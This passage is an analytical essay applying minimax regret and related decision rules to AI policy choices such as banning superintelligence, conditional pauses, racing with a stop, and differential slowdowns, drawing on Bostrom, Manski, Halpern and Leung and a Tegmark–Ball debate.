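The same ambiguity runs through *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate Liron Shapira hosted under the question "Should We BAN Superintelligence?", although the full motion included the word "until". Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, defended the motion by comparing AI with medicines and nuclear reactors. Under his proposal, a company could go ahead only once it had satisfied independent experts that its system was safe enough. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, remarked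 that this was a licensing regime rather than a ban.

Ball still opposed it, and two of his reasons amount to saying that "later" would turn out to be "never". The first is that nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it in a contained setting, so a law against building it would prevent the scientific consensus needed to lift the ban. An exemption for approved researchers would solve this, but Ball thinks it would create a dangerous monopoly. The second is that once a regulator can refuse permission, industries that AI threatens will demand further conditions, such as that a new model must not put anyone out of work, and a useful system might never meet them.

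The first reason has some support from Bostrom, who also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the actual system to study. But it concerns when a pause should begin, and it doesn't count against a pause that starts after the system exists and before its release. The second reason is harder to address by changing the terms of the pause. Bostrom thinks that allowing development once it meets safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, but that precise and sensible criteria could be hard to write.

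Treaty proposals are harder than the Statement to classify as "never" or "later". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, have published *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the book's website as an example of what governments could sign. The preamble refers to preventing superintelligence "under present conditions", which suggests that conditions could change. Yet Bostrom points out that their treaty has unlimited duration, although both seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with the help of genetically enhanced researchers.

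The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both of them work, has its own proposal, and the word "Premature" in its title implies "later". MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would halt dangerous advances until development can proceed without risks such as extinction, and would leave current, safe applications available. The core prohibition, however, does not include a condition for ending it. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), Article I forbids the signatories to develop or deploy superintelligence, and is modeled on the first article of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

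The advice on a treaty without an end date depends on whether it counts as "never" or "later". If racing is the only other option, minimax regret recommends racing when the treaty has the "never" payoffs of 40 in both states, and the treaty when it has the "later" payoffs of 80 and 70. Intending to build AI one day doesn't justify using the higher payoffs, because a very long pause loses much of its value for people who want the benefits themselves. If the pause lasted so long that its payoff was 45 in both states, its maximum regret would be 55 and racing's would be 45, so minimax regret would recommend racing, just as it does when the alternative is the ban.

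Whether a pause is too long again depends on whose lives count. At the death rate in Bostrom's basic model, only about 29 percent of the people alive today would live to see the end of a fifty-year pause. For someone who counts only those people, such a treaty is much closer to "never" than it sounds. For someone who gives equal weight to later generations, a fifty-year delay loses little, and the same treaty could score 80 or more if full speed is safe. Two officials could therefore agree on the treaty's text, its likely duration and the rule for choosing, and still put it in different rows. A pause meant to be temporary might also never end, because people keep postponing the restart.

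### Racing can have a "later" too

It would be unfair to let the slowing option improve with time but not the racing option. Hardly anyone defends racing regardless of what happens. Ball suspects that the leading companies would not release a model that seemed capable of overthrowing the US government. He has in mind developing quickly and stopping if something looks wrong.

Another option is to race but stop on warning signs. Suppose its payoff is 95 if full speed is safe, slightly less than plain racing because of monitoring and false alarms, and h if full speed is dangerous. If "later" is the only alternative and h is below 70, the maximum regret is 70 − h for racing with a stop and 15 for "later", so racing with a stop has the lower maximum regret when h exceeds 55.

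The table below shows how the advice depends on which version of each policy is on a two-option list. The first number in each bracket is the maximum regret of the racing option.

| Racing means | Slowing means a permanent ban | Slowing means "later" |
|---|---|---|
| Racing without a stop | Race (40 against 60) | Later (70 against 20) |
| Racing with a stop, h = 40 | Race (0 against 55) | Later (30 against 15) |
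| Racing with a stop, h = 60 | Race (0 against 55) | Race (10 against 15) |

Advocates of racing help their case by describing slowing as a ban, as advocates of slowing do by describing racing as reckless. A fair comparison uses the version of each policy that its supporters would carry out. When the comparison includes "later", the argument is mostly about h.

For h to be high, the warning signs must appear before the catastrophe, people must recognise them, and those in charge must stop in time. Tegmark's complaint in the debate bears on the third condition. No law at the time required a company in the United States to meet safety standards before releasing a superintelligence, so stopping would have depended on the company's own judgement. Ball replied that companies are liable for the harm they cause, but conceded that liability is no help if everyone is dead.

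Bostrom comes close to recommending a race with a stop. His advice, if pressed for some, is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until the capability exists, then being ready to slow down before releasing it widely. In his more detailed models, the best pause at that stage often lasts between a few months and a few years, and it can be worth speeding up beforehand to reach the period when safety research is most productive. Unlike a policy of waiting for a warning sign, this one includes a pause even if nothing has gone wrong, which matters if tests are unreliable. When Bostrom adds safety tests to the model, he assumes that a system fails a test with a probability equal to the risk it poses. Under that assumption, a system with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five, so a government that stopped only after a failed test would usually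 continue without pausing.

The threshold of 55 also depends on which options are listed. Adding plain racing back to a list of racing with a stop and "later" raises the best payoff if full speed is safe from 95 to 100, which raises the maximum regret of "later" from 15 to 20. Racing with a stop then wins if h exceeds 50. If h is 52, a government choosing between racing with a stop and "later" should choose "later", but if it also considers and rejects plain racing, it should race with a stop.

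## Adding partial and targeted slowdowns

A government could also stop some frontier development and let the rest continue, for example by banning further work at some companies but not others. Minimax regret tends to favour compromises like this.

In the first table, racing has a payoff of 100 if full speed is safe and 0 if it is dangerous, and a permanent ban has a payoff of 40 either way. Suppose the government can apply the ban to a share q of the industry, and the payoffs mix in proportion. This partial ban has a payoff of 100 − 60q if full speed is safe and 40q if it is dangerous, so its regrets are 60q and 40(1 − q). The first regret rises with q and the second falls, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at q = 0.4. The maximum regret there is 24, the same as for racing with probability 0.6 and banning with probability 0.4.

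Mixing the two options lowers maximum regret whatever the particular numbers are. Each pure option has no regret in one state and all its regret in the other, so a small move towards the opposite option always reduces the larger regret. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the general formula for the lowest maximum regret that a mix of two such options can achieve. It is the product of their maximum regrets divided by the sum, here 60 × 40 / 100 = 24. Without mixing, the government's lowest maximum regret is 40, the smaller of the two.

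Neither maximin nor expected value ranks the mixture above both a full ban and no ban. The mixture's worst payoff is 40q, which is highest when the ban covers everyone, so maximin still selects the full ban. The mixture's expected value is linear in q, so either a full ban or no ban is best, unless the probability of danger is exactly 60 percent, when every share gives the same expected value.

### Manski's case for diversifying

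The economist Charles Manski has long recommended minimax regret partly because it leads to diversification. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, considers a planner who knows how well an existing treatment works but knows only a lower and an upper bound for a new one. The share of people who should get the new treatment is

(upper bound − value of existing treatment) / (upper bound − lower bound)

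If the ban is the existing treatment, worth 40, and racing is the new one, worth anything from 0 to 100, the formula assigns 60 percent to racing, as above.

Manski's main example is an imaginary disease, x-pox, that infects everyone and kills anyone who goes untreated. There are two treatments, and doctors know that one of them works but not which. Taking both is fatal. A health agency can give everyone the same treatment, so that everybody lives or everybody dies, or it can give each treatment to half the population and be certain of saving half. Manski thinks people can reasonably argue for either. The case for splitting the population is stronger if the disease comes in two waves, because the agency learns from the first wave which treatment works and can then save everyone in the second.

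One objection is that splitting treats identical people differently. Manski replies that they all have the same chance of each treatment beforehand, and that Americans already accept random tax audits and random calls for jury service. Still, *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that laws or norms of equal treatment often prevent a planner from splitting a population. Such rules would probably be an obstacle here too, since a company allowed to race while its competitors were not would gain a large commercial advantage.

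A worse problem for AI is one Manski raises about climate policy. Governments could impose different emissions rules on different firms, but they could not confine the consequences to those firms, because everyone shares one planet.

### Catastrophes that don't come in fractions

With x-pox, the wrong treatment kills only the people who take it. But if one company loses control of a dangerous AI system, the companies that stopped work are no safer than the ones that didn't, so stopping 40 percent of the industry would not provide 40 percent of the ban's protection. In the table, the mixture's payoff if full speed is dangerous would be close to 0 instead of 16, and its maximum regret would be about 40, no better than racing's.

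The argument from learning also fails. Manski cites Justice Louis Brandeis, who praised American federalism because a single state could try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". A race to build dangerous AI would not meet that condition, and if it caused extinction, nobody would be left to benefit from what was learned.

Many other harms from AI can be partial. A school district that allowed chatbots in half its classrooms would limit any damage to those classrooms and learn something useful. Manski's argument works well for choices like that. But the payoff of a partial ban on frontier development depends on how the danger changes with the number of companies still racing, and there is no reason to expect that relationship to be linear. If the danger came mainly from companies hurrying to beat each other, stopping a few of them might remove most of it.

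Slowing everybody down by the same amount avoids the problem of unequal treatment. But suppose the slowdown only delays the outcome, and yields 70 if full speed is safe and 0 if it is dangerous. Racing then dominates the slowdown, because it is better if full speed is safe and equal if it is dangerous. Minimax regret alone doesn't exclude the slowdown, because both options have a maximum regret of 40. This is why Dominitz and Manski have the decision maker eliminate dominated options in a separate step before applying any rule. With that step, adding the slowdown to the list doesn't change the advice.

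The result is fragile, though. If the slowdown paid 1 instead of 0 in the dangerous state, racing would no longer dominate it, and the slowdown would win with a maximum regret of 39. The government would be giving up 30 points in one state to gain 1 in the other. So the advice depends heavily, perhaps too heavily, on whether slowing down provides any protection.

### Why slower is not automatically safer

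Slowing down affects two possible dangers of AI development differently. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, takes the distinction between them from Bostrom. State hazard comes from existing models at a given level of capability, and it builds up with every month they stay in use. ("State" here means a level of capability, not a state in the decision table.) Step hazard comes from moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capability advances, not on how long the advance takes.

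Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months. Unless people use the time to make the models safer, step hazard stays the same and state hazard grows. Suppose, for illustration, that an advance takes a year at full speed, existing models add 0.01 to the hazard each month, and the advance itself adds 0.10 however long it takes. A total hazard of H corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−H). At full speed the total is 0.22, or about a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. At half speed it is 0.34, or about 29 percent. Half speed is safer only if safety work cuts its total hazard by more than 35 percent.

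In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) make a related argument about technology in general. Faster development shortens the time spent at each level of technology and makes society richer sooner, and so more willing to pay for safety. They conclude that acceleration typically increases the overall risk only if policy fails badly enough or acceleration itself contributes enough to the danger. Critics of AI companies could fairly reply that both exceptions may apply. The argument also concerns acceleration that is neutral between sectors, so it doesn't show that speeding up the most dangerous work is safe or that slowing only that work is harmful.

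The best argument for waiting is that people learn while they wait. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), society learns about a technology both by developing it and by letting time pass. Restraint now keeps open the choice of halting later if the technology turns out to be too dangerous. They also say the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, because stronger systems haven't caused significant harm and building them has taught people a lot. That is some evidence for learning by doing, although we can infer little about much more capable systems from the absence of a catastrophe so far.

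### Slowing only the dangerous work

A differential slowdown restrains the most dangerous capabilities while safety work and beneficial uses continue. Suppose this option is worth 70 if full speed is safe and 50 if full speed is dangerous.

| Option | Payoff if safe at full speed | Payoff if dangerous at full speed | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
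| Racing | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Permanent ban | 40 | 40 | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| Differential slowdown | 70 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Minimax regret recommends the differential slowdown and still ranks racing ahead of the ban. The slowdown does much better than a mixture of racing and the ban could. Banning half the industry would match the slowdown's payoff of 70 if full speed is safe, but its payoff would be only 20 if full speed is dangerous. Even that generously assumes that a half ban's payoffs fall halfway between those of racing and a full ban.

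A more effective slowdown would move racing behind the ban in the ranking, though the government would still choose the slowdown. As with "later", the ranking changes once the slowdown's payoff in the dangerous state exceeds 60. At a payoff of 65, for example, racing has a maximum regret of 65, while the ban's stays at 60.

A conditional pause with the earlier payoffs of 80 and 70 would dominate this slowdown. The slowdown therefore matters mainly to people who doubt that governments could carry out such a pause, or who think its payoffs would be lower.

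State hazard could also lower the slowdown's payoff in the state where full speed is safe, because a dangerous period might be safe only if we get through it quickly. If the payoff fell from 70 to below 50, racing would have the smaller maximum regret.

Gan's simulations give some idea of which slowdowns are likely to help. They use a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly every cognitive task. At full speed, this takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. These figures are the group's judgements, not measurements, so the comparisons between policies are more informative than the absolute numbers.

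One of the group's proposals is a set of "compute floors", which reserve minimum shares of a company's computing power for customers (70 percent in its example) and for published safety research (25 percent). Gan's version cuts capability research from 50 percent of computing power to 7.7 percent and lengthens the period to 30 months. If safety research achieves nothing, the floors raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. But across ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works, they lower it by 15 to 71 points.

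Another proposal would make companies use older models, nine months behind in the group's example, for their own AI research. This slows progress without moving computing power into safety work, and the results are less reliable, ranging from a 36-point fall in the probability of catastrophe to a 12-point rise in the same ten cases. Gan concludes that moving computing power into safety research early reduces risk most consistently. A company could take that computing power from its customers without reducing capability research. If the safety research failed, the customers would have lost some service, but the risk would be no higher.

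### What "low-regret" means in practice

A 2026 report by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes a definition of "pacing" in response to the *Pacing the Frontier* statement. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing power out of that research and into other work, which could include serving customers, building applications, making models safer or making society more resilient.

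This is a differential slowdown with a trigger. A company carries on as before until it crosses a threshold, and even afterwards AI might improve much faster than it does today. The Institute doesn't think automation currently justifies the shift. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, to write the guidelines now in case they are needed.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the report by Fist, Khan and colleagues, lists steps the United States could take in the meantime. These include public reporting by AI companies, a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment to China. It uses "low-regret" in the everyday sense. Its criteria include whether a measure is cheap or useful even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely. They don't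 involve comparing each measure with the best option in every state, which minimax regret requires.

The everyday test covers only half of what the formal rule measures, because it ignores how an option performs if the danger is real. Suppose racing with better public reporting pays 98 if full speed is safe and 5 if it is dangerous. The reporting barely lowers the payoff when the danger is absent, so the option is low-regret in the everyday sense. But if the differential slowdown is also available, the option falls 45 short of the best choice in the dangerous state. The authors offer their recommendations as preparation, and a government could adopt most of them whether it later raced or slowed, so this isn't a criticism of the recommendations themselves. The everyday test also has the advantage that how much a measure lowers the payoff when the danger is absent doesn't depend on which other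 options are on the list.

Some of the recommendations could add an international differential slowdown to the list of options. The Institute warns that without better ways to verify what computer chips are doing, pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing", because countries that can't check each other's work may have to shut down whole data centres to enforce a limit on one kind of research. By the Institute's count, barely 50 people in the world work on verification, so this kind of slowdown may not be feasible yet.

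### Can anyone separate safety from capability?

A differential slowdown requires somebody to decide which work is dangerous and which is protective. Gan notes that outsiders can distinguish training a model from running it for customers, but that safety research is harder to distinguish from capability research. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both easier to control and more useful. A company could relabel its capability work as safety work and keep racing. A strict regulator could block research that would have reduced the danger, and the policy would then only cause delay.

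One reply is to count only published safety research, as the AI Futures Project's floors do, so that outside experts can judge it. This should discourage crude relabelling, although publication could give rivals useful methods. Another reply is to rely on changes that are easier to check, such as moving computing power from training to customers, though this produces no safety knowledge. The Institute's proposals on resilience look more promising, because nobody is likely to confuse screening DNA orders or stockpiling respirators with building a stronger model. But they help much less against a system that escapes human control than against engineered diseases.

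Ball's first objection to a ban also applies here in a milder form, because safety researchers may need to study the strongest models. Gan tests a case where safety research triples in productivity as models improve, and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by the end. On those assumptions, waiting for better models gains little. A year-long pause devoted partly to safety lowers the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points if it begins about nine months in, the best time to start, and by 44.8 points if it begins at once.

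Supporters can also say that the separation need not be perfect, but minimax regret makes this reply look stronger than it is. If relabelling and mistakes cut the differential slowdown's payoff in the dangerous state from 50 to 10, its maximum regret would still be 30, the lowest of any option. But once that payoff falls below 20, either racing or the ban has a higher expected value than the slowdown at every probability of danger. Someone who expects the separation to fail that badly has good reason to reject the slowdown, even without knowing how likely the danger is.

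## What happens when an option is lost or a plan is not kept

So far, every option has stayed available until the government chose. In practice, negotiations collapse, deadlines pass, and one decision rules out another. The computer scientists Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, ask whether a decision maker should keep measuring regret against an option that is gone. They separate the menu, which contains the options she can still choose, from the comparison set, which contains the options she measures regret against. The two are usually the same, but an option that is no longer available could stay in the comparison set.

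### When talks on a pause fail

Suppose a government can race, impose a permanent ban or join the conditional pause called "later". As before, racing has a payoff of 100 if full speed is safe and 0 if it is dangerous. The ban's payoff is 40 in either case, and the payoff of "later" is 80 if full speed is safe and 70 if it is dangerous. Minimax regret recommends "later". The government opens talks with its rivals, but the talks fail, and only racing and the ban remain. The maximum regrets are now as follows.

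| Comparison set | Racing | Permanent ban | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing and the ban | 40 | 60 | Race |
| Racing, the ban and "later" | 70 | 60 | Permanent ban |

If the government stops comparing its options with the lost pause, minimax regret recommends racing. If it keeps the pause in the comparison, minimax regret recommends the ban, because racing when AI turns out to be dangerous then falls 70 short of what the pause would have achieved, instead of 40 short of the ban.

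The right comparison depends largely on why the pause is unavailable. Halpern and Leung define a forgone opportunity as a plan that the decision maker's own earlier actions have ruled out. A government that had an agreement ready to sign and let it lapse has forgone the pause in this sense. But if its rivals were never going to agree, nothing it did would have produced a payoff of 80 or 70, and it seems odd to measure the regret of racing against those payoffs.

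There are four possible states if we count the rivals' attitude, because full speed is either safe or dangerous and the rivals are either willing or unwilling. If holding talks causes no loss, the plan "negotiate, and race if the talks fail" has a maximum regret of 40, and "negotiate, and impose a ban if the talks fail" has one of 60. The government should therefore plan from the start to race if the talks fail, and it has no reason to change its mind when they do. The case for the ban holds only if a pause was available to the government.

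### Build now, pause later

A government can also lose an option by carrying out the first part of its own plan. Halpern and Leung's main example shows how, and is easy to adapt to AI. Suppose there are two stages, development and deployment, and three plans with hypothetical payoffs.

| Plan | Payoff if AI is safe | Payoff if AI is dangerous | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous | Maximum regret |
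|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause from the start | 0 | 25 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Build, then pause | 10 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Build throughout | 20 | 5 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Following minimax regret, the government starts building and plans to pause before deployment. By the time it is due to pause, pausing from the start is no longer an option. If it measures regret against only the two remaining plans, the maximum regret is 10 for pausing and 5 for continuing to build, so it continues. If it measures regret against all three original plans, the maximums are still 15 for pausing and 20 for continuing, so it pauses as planned.

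The government has learned nothing about AI between the two stages, and no payoff has changed. Pausing from the start was the best plan only if AI is dangerous, where it beat the next best plan by 15. So as long as it stays in the comparison set, it adds 15 to the regret of both other plans in that state. The choice reverses as in the earlier cases, except that here the rejected option drops off the list automatically when the government starts to build.

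In the original example, a student has an exam in two days. She can study on both days, play today and study tomorrow, or play on both days. If the exam is hard, studying on both days earns her a reward for beating her classmates, and not studying at all brings a penalty. The numbers above satisfy Halpern and Leung's conditions if each day of play is worth 10, the reward 25 and the penalty 15. The student plays today, planning to study tomorrow, but when tomorrow comes she plays again. Halpern and Leung offer this as an explanation of procrastination, which standard decision theory struggles to account for when the procrastinator learns nothing new.

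Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also advises building first and pausing later ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). He maximises expected value, which doesn't produce this kind of reversal. But a government that adopted his plan and recalculated its regret just before the pause might not pause.

Breaking the plan can also leave the government worse off whatever the truth about AI. Suppose that pausing later requires preparation, such as training inspectors, and that the payoffs of 10 already include the cost. If the government prepares and then builds on anyway, it gets 19 or 4 instead of 20 or 5. At the start, minimax regret still recommends preparing and pausing. At the second stage, if regret is measured only against the remaining options, the maximum regret is 9 for pausing and 6 for building on, so minimax regret recommends building on. The government then ends up 1 point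 worse off in both states than if it had built on without preparing. This counts heavily against dropping lost options from the comparison, since hardly anyone would defend choosing a dominated plan.

### Why a fixed comparison set helps

Halpern and Leung say that a decision maker has no preference reversals if a plan that is among the best at one point is still among the best at every later point where she can carry it out. They prove that minimax regret avoids these reversals if the comparison set stays constant and she learns nothing new. The same holds for versions of the rule that use a set of probability distributions.

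If the comparison set and the possible states stay the same, so does each plan's maximum regret. The plan with the lowest maximum regret therefore still has the lowest when another option is lost. In the building example, maximum regret stays at 15 for pausing later and 20 for building.

However, this result has little bearing on the failed talks, because the best option there was the pause, and the government can't keep to a plan that is no longer available. Leaving "later" in the comparison set preserves the old ranking of the ban above racing, but the requirement doesn't apply to the ranking of options that the government had already rejected.

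Halpern and Leung also show that a decision maker can be sure of keeping her plans only if she keeps lost options in the comparison set. To adapt their argument to the building example, suppose a second government never had the option of pausing from the start. Its maximum regret is 10 for building and then pausing and 5 for building throughout, so it plans to build throughout. After the first stage, both governments face the same two options with the same payoffs. If both ignore lost options, they must make the same choice, and one of them breaks its plan.

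### When a test result arrives

Keeping the comparison set fixed isn't enough when the decision maker learns something. Suppose the choice is again between racing and the ban, without "later", and a free safety test gives the wrong answer one time in ten. The plan to race after a pass and impose the ban after a failure has an average payoff of 94 if full speed is safe and 36 if it is dangerous. Its maximum regret is 6, compared with 40 for racing and 60 for the ban, so minimax regret recommends following the test.

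Suppose the system fails the test. A safe system also fails one time in ten, so both states are still possible. If the government recalculates, the maximum regrets are 40 for racing and 60 for the ban, the same as before, so it would go ahead with a system that had just failed. Keeping the comparison set fixed makes no difference, because the best payoffs in the two states are still 100 and 40.

This weakens one of Savage's reasons for preferring minimax regret to maximin, which was that minimax regret lets people make use of imperfect tests. Someone following the rule does use the test if she chooses a plan in advance, but not if she applies the rule again after seeing the result. In Savage's ladder example, someone who recalculated after the ladder passed its test would replace it anyway.

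*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* traces the problem to the lack of probabilities. Minimax regret is equivalent to considering every possible prior belief about the states. If the evidence could have occurred in every state, updating each belief separately gives the same full range of beliefs as before, so the decision maker has learned nothing.

Halpern and Leung's remedy, likelihood updating, attaches weights to probability distributions and raises the weight of those that predicted the evidence well. The test example needs only a weight for each of the two states. A dangerous system fails 90 percent of the time and a safe one 10 percent, so after a failure "dangerous" has a weight of 1 and "safe" a weight of 1/9. Multiplying the regrets by these weights gives a maximum of 40 for racing and about 6.7 for the ban. After a pass, the figures are about 4.4 for racing and 60 for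 the ban. With likelihood updating, the government therefore keeps to its plan after either result.

But likelihood updating doesn't always prevent reversals. In another version of the exam example, the exam may also be short or long, and after the first day the student learns whether it is hard or easy. Halpern and Leung describe weighted beliefs under which she plans to study on the second day, but then prefers to play whether she learns that the exam is hard or that it is easy.

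To rule out such cases, Halpern and Leung add a condition on beliefs called rectangularity. Roughly, if the decision maker considers one view about how likely each piece of news is and another about what the news would mean, she must also consider the two together. The condition isn't met if, for example, everyone the government listens to either expects the system to fail and thinks failures mean little, or expects it to pass and thinks failures mean a lot. Halpern and Leung acknowledge that people's beliefs often don't satisfy rectangularity, so a government can't assume that its own do.

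### The case for ignoring what is gone

The best argument against keeping lost options also comes from the two governments that face the same choice after the first stage. They have the same plans open to them, with the same consequences, so it is hard to see why one should pause and the other keep building. Halpern and Leung cite the economist Peter Hammond for the view that only the remaining options matter, known in this debate as consequentialism. Another economist, Mark Machina, describes it as "snipping" the decision tree at the present and throwing the rest away. If AI is dangerous, pausing now won't recover the 25 points that an earlier pause would have secured.

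Halpern and Leung point out that people sometimes think about lost opportunities, as when somebody choosing a job compares it with what a different career might have offered. This shows that the habit is common but not that it is sensible. A better reason to consider lost options is that a government which ignores them can abandon its best plan even when events unfold as it expected, and can pay for preparations that it then wastes. Keeping the lost option in the comparison set lets the government judge the plan by the same standard throughout.

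A consequentialist could answer that the fault lies with minimax regret. Someone who maximises expected value can ignore lost options and still keep her plans. In this example, she would also never choose to build and then pause. If p is the probability that AI is dangerous, pausing from the start is worth 25p and building throughout is worth 20 − 15p. The better of these is always worth at least 12.5, while building and then pausing is worth 10. The fixed comparison set therefore preserves a plan that never has the highest expected value, whatever the probability of danger.

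Without probabilities, it is difficult to drop lost options from the comparison set and still never reverse a plan. Halpern and Leung report a result by the economist Takashi Hayashi about people who minimise expected regret over a set of probability distributions. If these people do both, they must have a single probability distribution at every stage after the first, so from then on they are maximising expected value.

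Anyone who keeps lost options on the list must decide for how long. Halpern and Leung suggest that recently lost options might deserve more weight than old ones, where the regret measured against each option is multiplied by its weight. Suppose the government lets an agreement on "later" lapse and reduces the weight of "later" by a tenth each year. After one year, the weight is 0.9, and the maximum regret is 63 for racing and 60 for the ban. After two years, the weight is 0.81, and racing's maximum regret falls to about 57, while the ban's stays at 60. The advice changes from a ban to racing only because time has passed, so letting the weights fade brings back the problem that keeping the option was meant to solve.

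### Foreseeing one's own change of mind

A government might instead predict that it will break its plan. Economists call such a planner "sophisticated". It works backwards from the last stage, predicts what it will do there, and discards any plan that it won't carry out.

In the building example, the government foresees that it will keep building when the time comes to pause, so it cannot carry out the plan of building and then pausing. It must choose between pausing from the start and building throughout, which both have a maximum regret of 20. If pausing from the start were worth 26 instead of 25 in the dangerous state, it would have the lower maximum regret, 20 against 21. If it were worth 24, building throughout would have the lower maximum regret, 19 against 20. Foresight keeps the government from making useless preparations, but leaves it close to indifferent between the two plans it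 originally ranked lowest.

A sophisticated planner must also decide whether to measure regret against plans she knows she won't carry out. Hayashi leaves them out. Halpern and Leung's earlier paper, *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013), suggests that either choice might be justified. The choice makes no difference in the building example, because building and then pausing isn't the best plan in either state. But suppose a government knows it would never carry out "later". Minimax regret then recommends the ban if the comparison set includes "later" and racing if it doesn't. Leaving it out seems more reasonable, for the same reason as when the rivals were never going to agree.

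The government would do better to bind itself, for example by passing a law now that requires a pause before deployment. If the law holds, the plan with a maximum regret of 15 becomes achievable again. Minimax regret would justify giving up to 5 points in each state to bind the government this way, since a loss of 5 would raise the plan's maximum regret to 20, the same as for the other two plans. A later government could still repeal the law, and it would have the same reason to skip the pause as a government that had never bound itself.

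Binding rules also do harm if they prevent people from responding to what they learn. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* gives the example of a drug regulator that publishes its approval rule and then, perhaps for good reasons, rejects a drug whose trial results meet every condition. A law that makes the pause depend on safety tests is more flexible than one that fixes dates, and Bostrom favours a policy that responds to evidence over a launch date chosen in advance. He adds that the value of testing depends on whether decision makers are willing and able to act on the results. A government that recalculated its maximum regret after each test would not meet that condition.

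As an alternative to commitment, *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* proposes rules for choosing plans that the decision maker will still want to follow after any possible result. These rules require probabilities for the evidence, but not necessarily for the underlying states. That helps when people know roughly what studies tend to find but cannot put probabilities on every possible explanation. It helps much less with the safety test, because the probability of a failed test determines the probability of danger. If the test is wrong one time in ten, the probability that the system fails is 0.1 + 0.8p, where p is the probability of danger, so anyone who thinks the system has a 50 percent chance of failing must also assign a 50 percent probability to danger.

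### Would Bostrom's model wait forever?

A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised a similar worry about waiting. Suppose Bostrom's model recommends a three-year delay. A year later, the people then alive will still have about 40 years left on average. The commenter argued that running the model again would therefore produce the same three-year recommendation, and nobody would ever launch.

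In the basic model, recalculating the best delay later doesn't change the launch date, because the risk falls while people wait. With an initial risk of 50 percent and safety research that removes a tenth of the risk each year, the best delay is 9.4 years. After one year, the risk is 45 percent and the best delay is a further 8.4 years. The threshold for launching, a risk of about 19 percent, doesn't depend on when anyone runs the calculation. It also stays fixed when people discount future years at a constant rate.

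The delay would repeat only if safety research had achieved nothing during the year. People who saw no progress year after year should lower their estimate of how much waiting helps. If they lowered it to 1 percent a year, the basic model would recommend launching immediately with the risk at 50 percent.

Bostrom's models with risk aversion are less stable because each additional year of life is worth less in them than the one before. A new calculation leaves out the years people have lived since the last one, so dying in a failed launch looks worse than it did in the original plan, and the recommended date can move back. The commenter's conclusion was too strong, but the worry is reasonable for these models.

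Bostrom comes closest to answering this in a footnote in the paper, where he describes two ways people might postpone a launch indefinitely. First, they may care far more about immediate consequences than about slightly later ones, so each time a launch date arrives, they think "not today". He compares this to someone who has resolved to swim but balks at the cold water, which would imply a discount rate of around 50 percent a minute. Second, the people in charge may always be neither very old nor very sick, and so have personal reasons to wait. By the time the launch date comes, others like them may have taken over, with their own reasons for delay.

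He thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, and is more concerned about a single dominant developer or an international body with broad discretion over timing. He also sees less danger of a permanent halt if a leading company pauses on its own than under a tightly enforced global ban. The company's pause ends when a competitor catches up, but under the ban no competitor could continue development. This is plausible, but competition could also end a delay while the risk was still far above the level at which his own model recommends launching.

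Both problems involve putting something off, but they have different causes. The government that planned to pause keeps building because it has dropped a lost option from its comparison set. In Bostrom's models, the score of each launch date depends only on what would happen if people launched then, so it makes no difference whether they remember the dates they have missed. Endless waiting would have to come from impatience, a change in whose interests count, or a calculation that leaves out the years already lived. Keeping the comparison set fixed wouldn't solve any of these. Competition makes endless delay less likely, but it gives a government that has promised to pause another reason to keep building.

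## Which options belong on the list

Leaving a pause off the list as unworkable can change minimax regret's advice from slowing to racing, as in the three-state example. Whether a pause belongs on the list depends on what people mean by calling it unrealistic.

### Leaving an option off, or listing it with a low payoff

In that example, the conditional pause has a payoff of 0 in state R, where rivals break their agreements. Two advisers could agree on this, yet one might leave the pause off the list because it might fail, while the other lists it with its payoff of 0. Using minimax regret, the first adviser would recommend racing, which has a maximum regret of 40, compared with 45 for slowing. The second would recommend slowing, which has a maximum regret of 50, compared with 60 for the pause and 90 for racing.

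The adviser who lists the pause has the better case, because a government that can order its developers to stop has that option even if stopping might turn out badly. The pause's payoff in R already includes the bad result. Removing the pause because of R also removes its payoff of 90 in H, where it works well.

But the pause should come off the list if the government couldn't carry it out in any state, perhaps because it had no legal power over developers or no way to tell whether they had stopped. The 90 would then measure something the government could never have achieved.

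Sometimes "unrealistic" only means that politicians would never agree to an option. That is a poor reason to leave it off the list when politicians are asking for the advice, because a prediction that ministers won't choose a pause doesn't help a minister decide whether to choose one. The prediction matters more if it is about a later government that could end the pause early.

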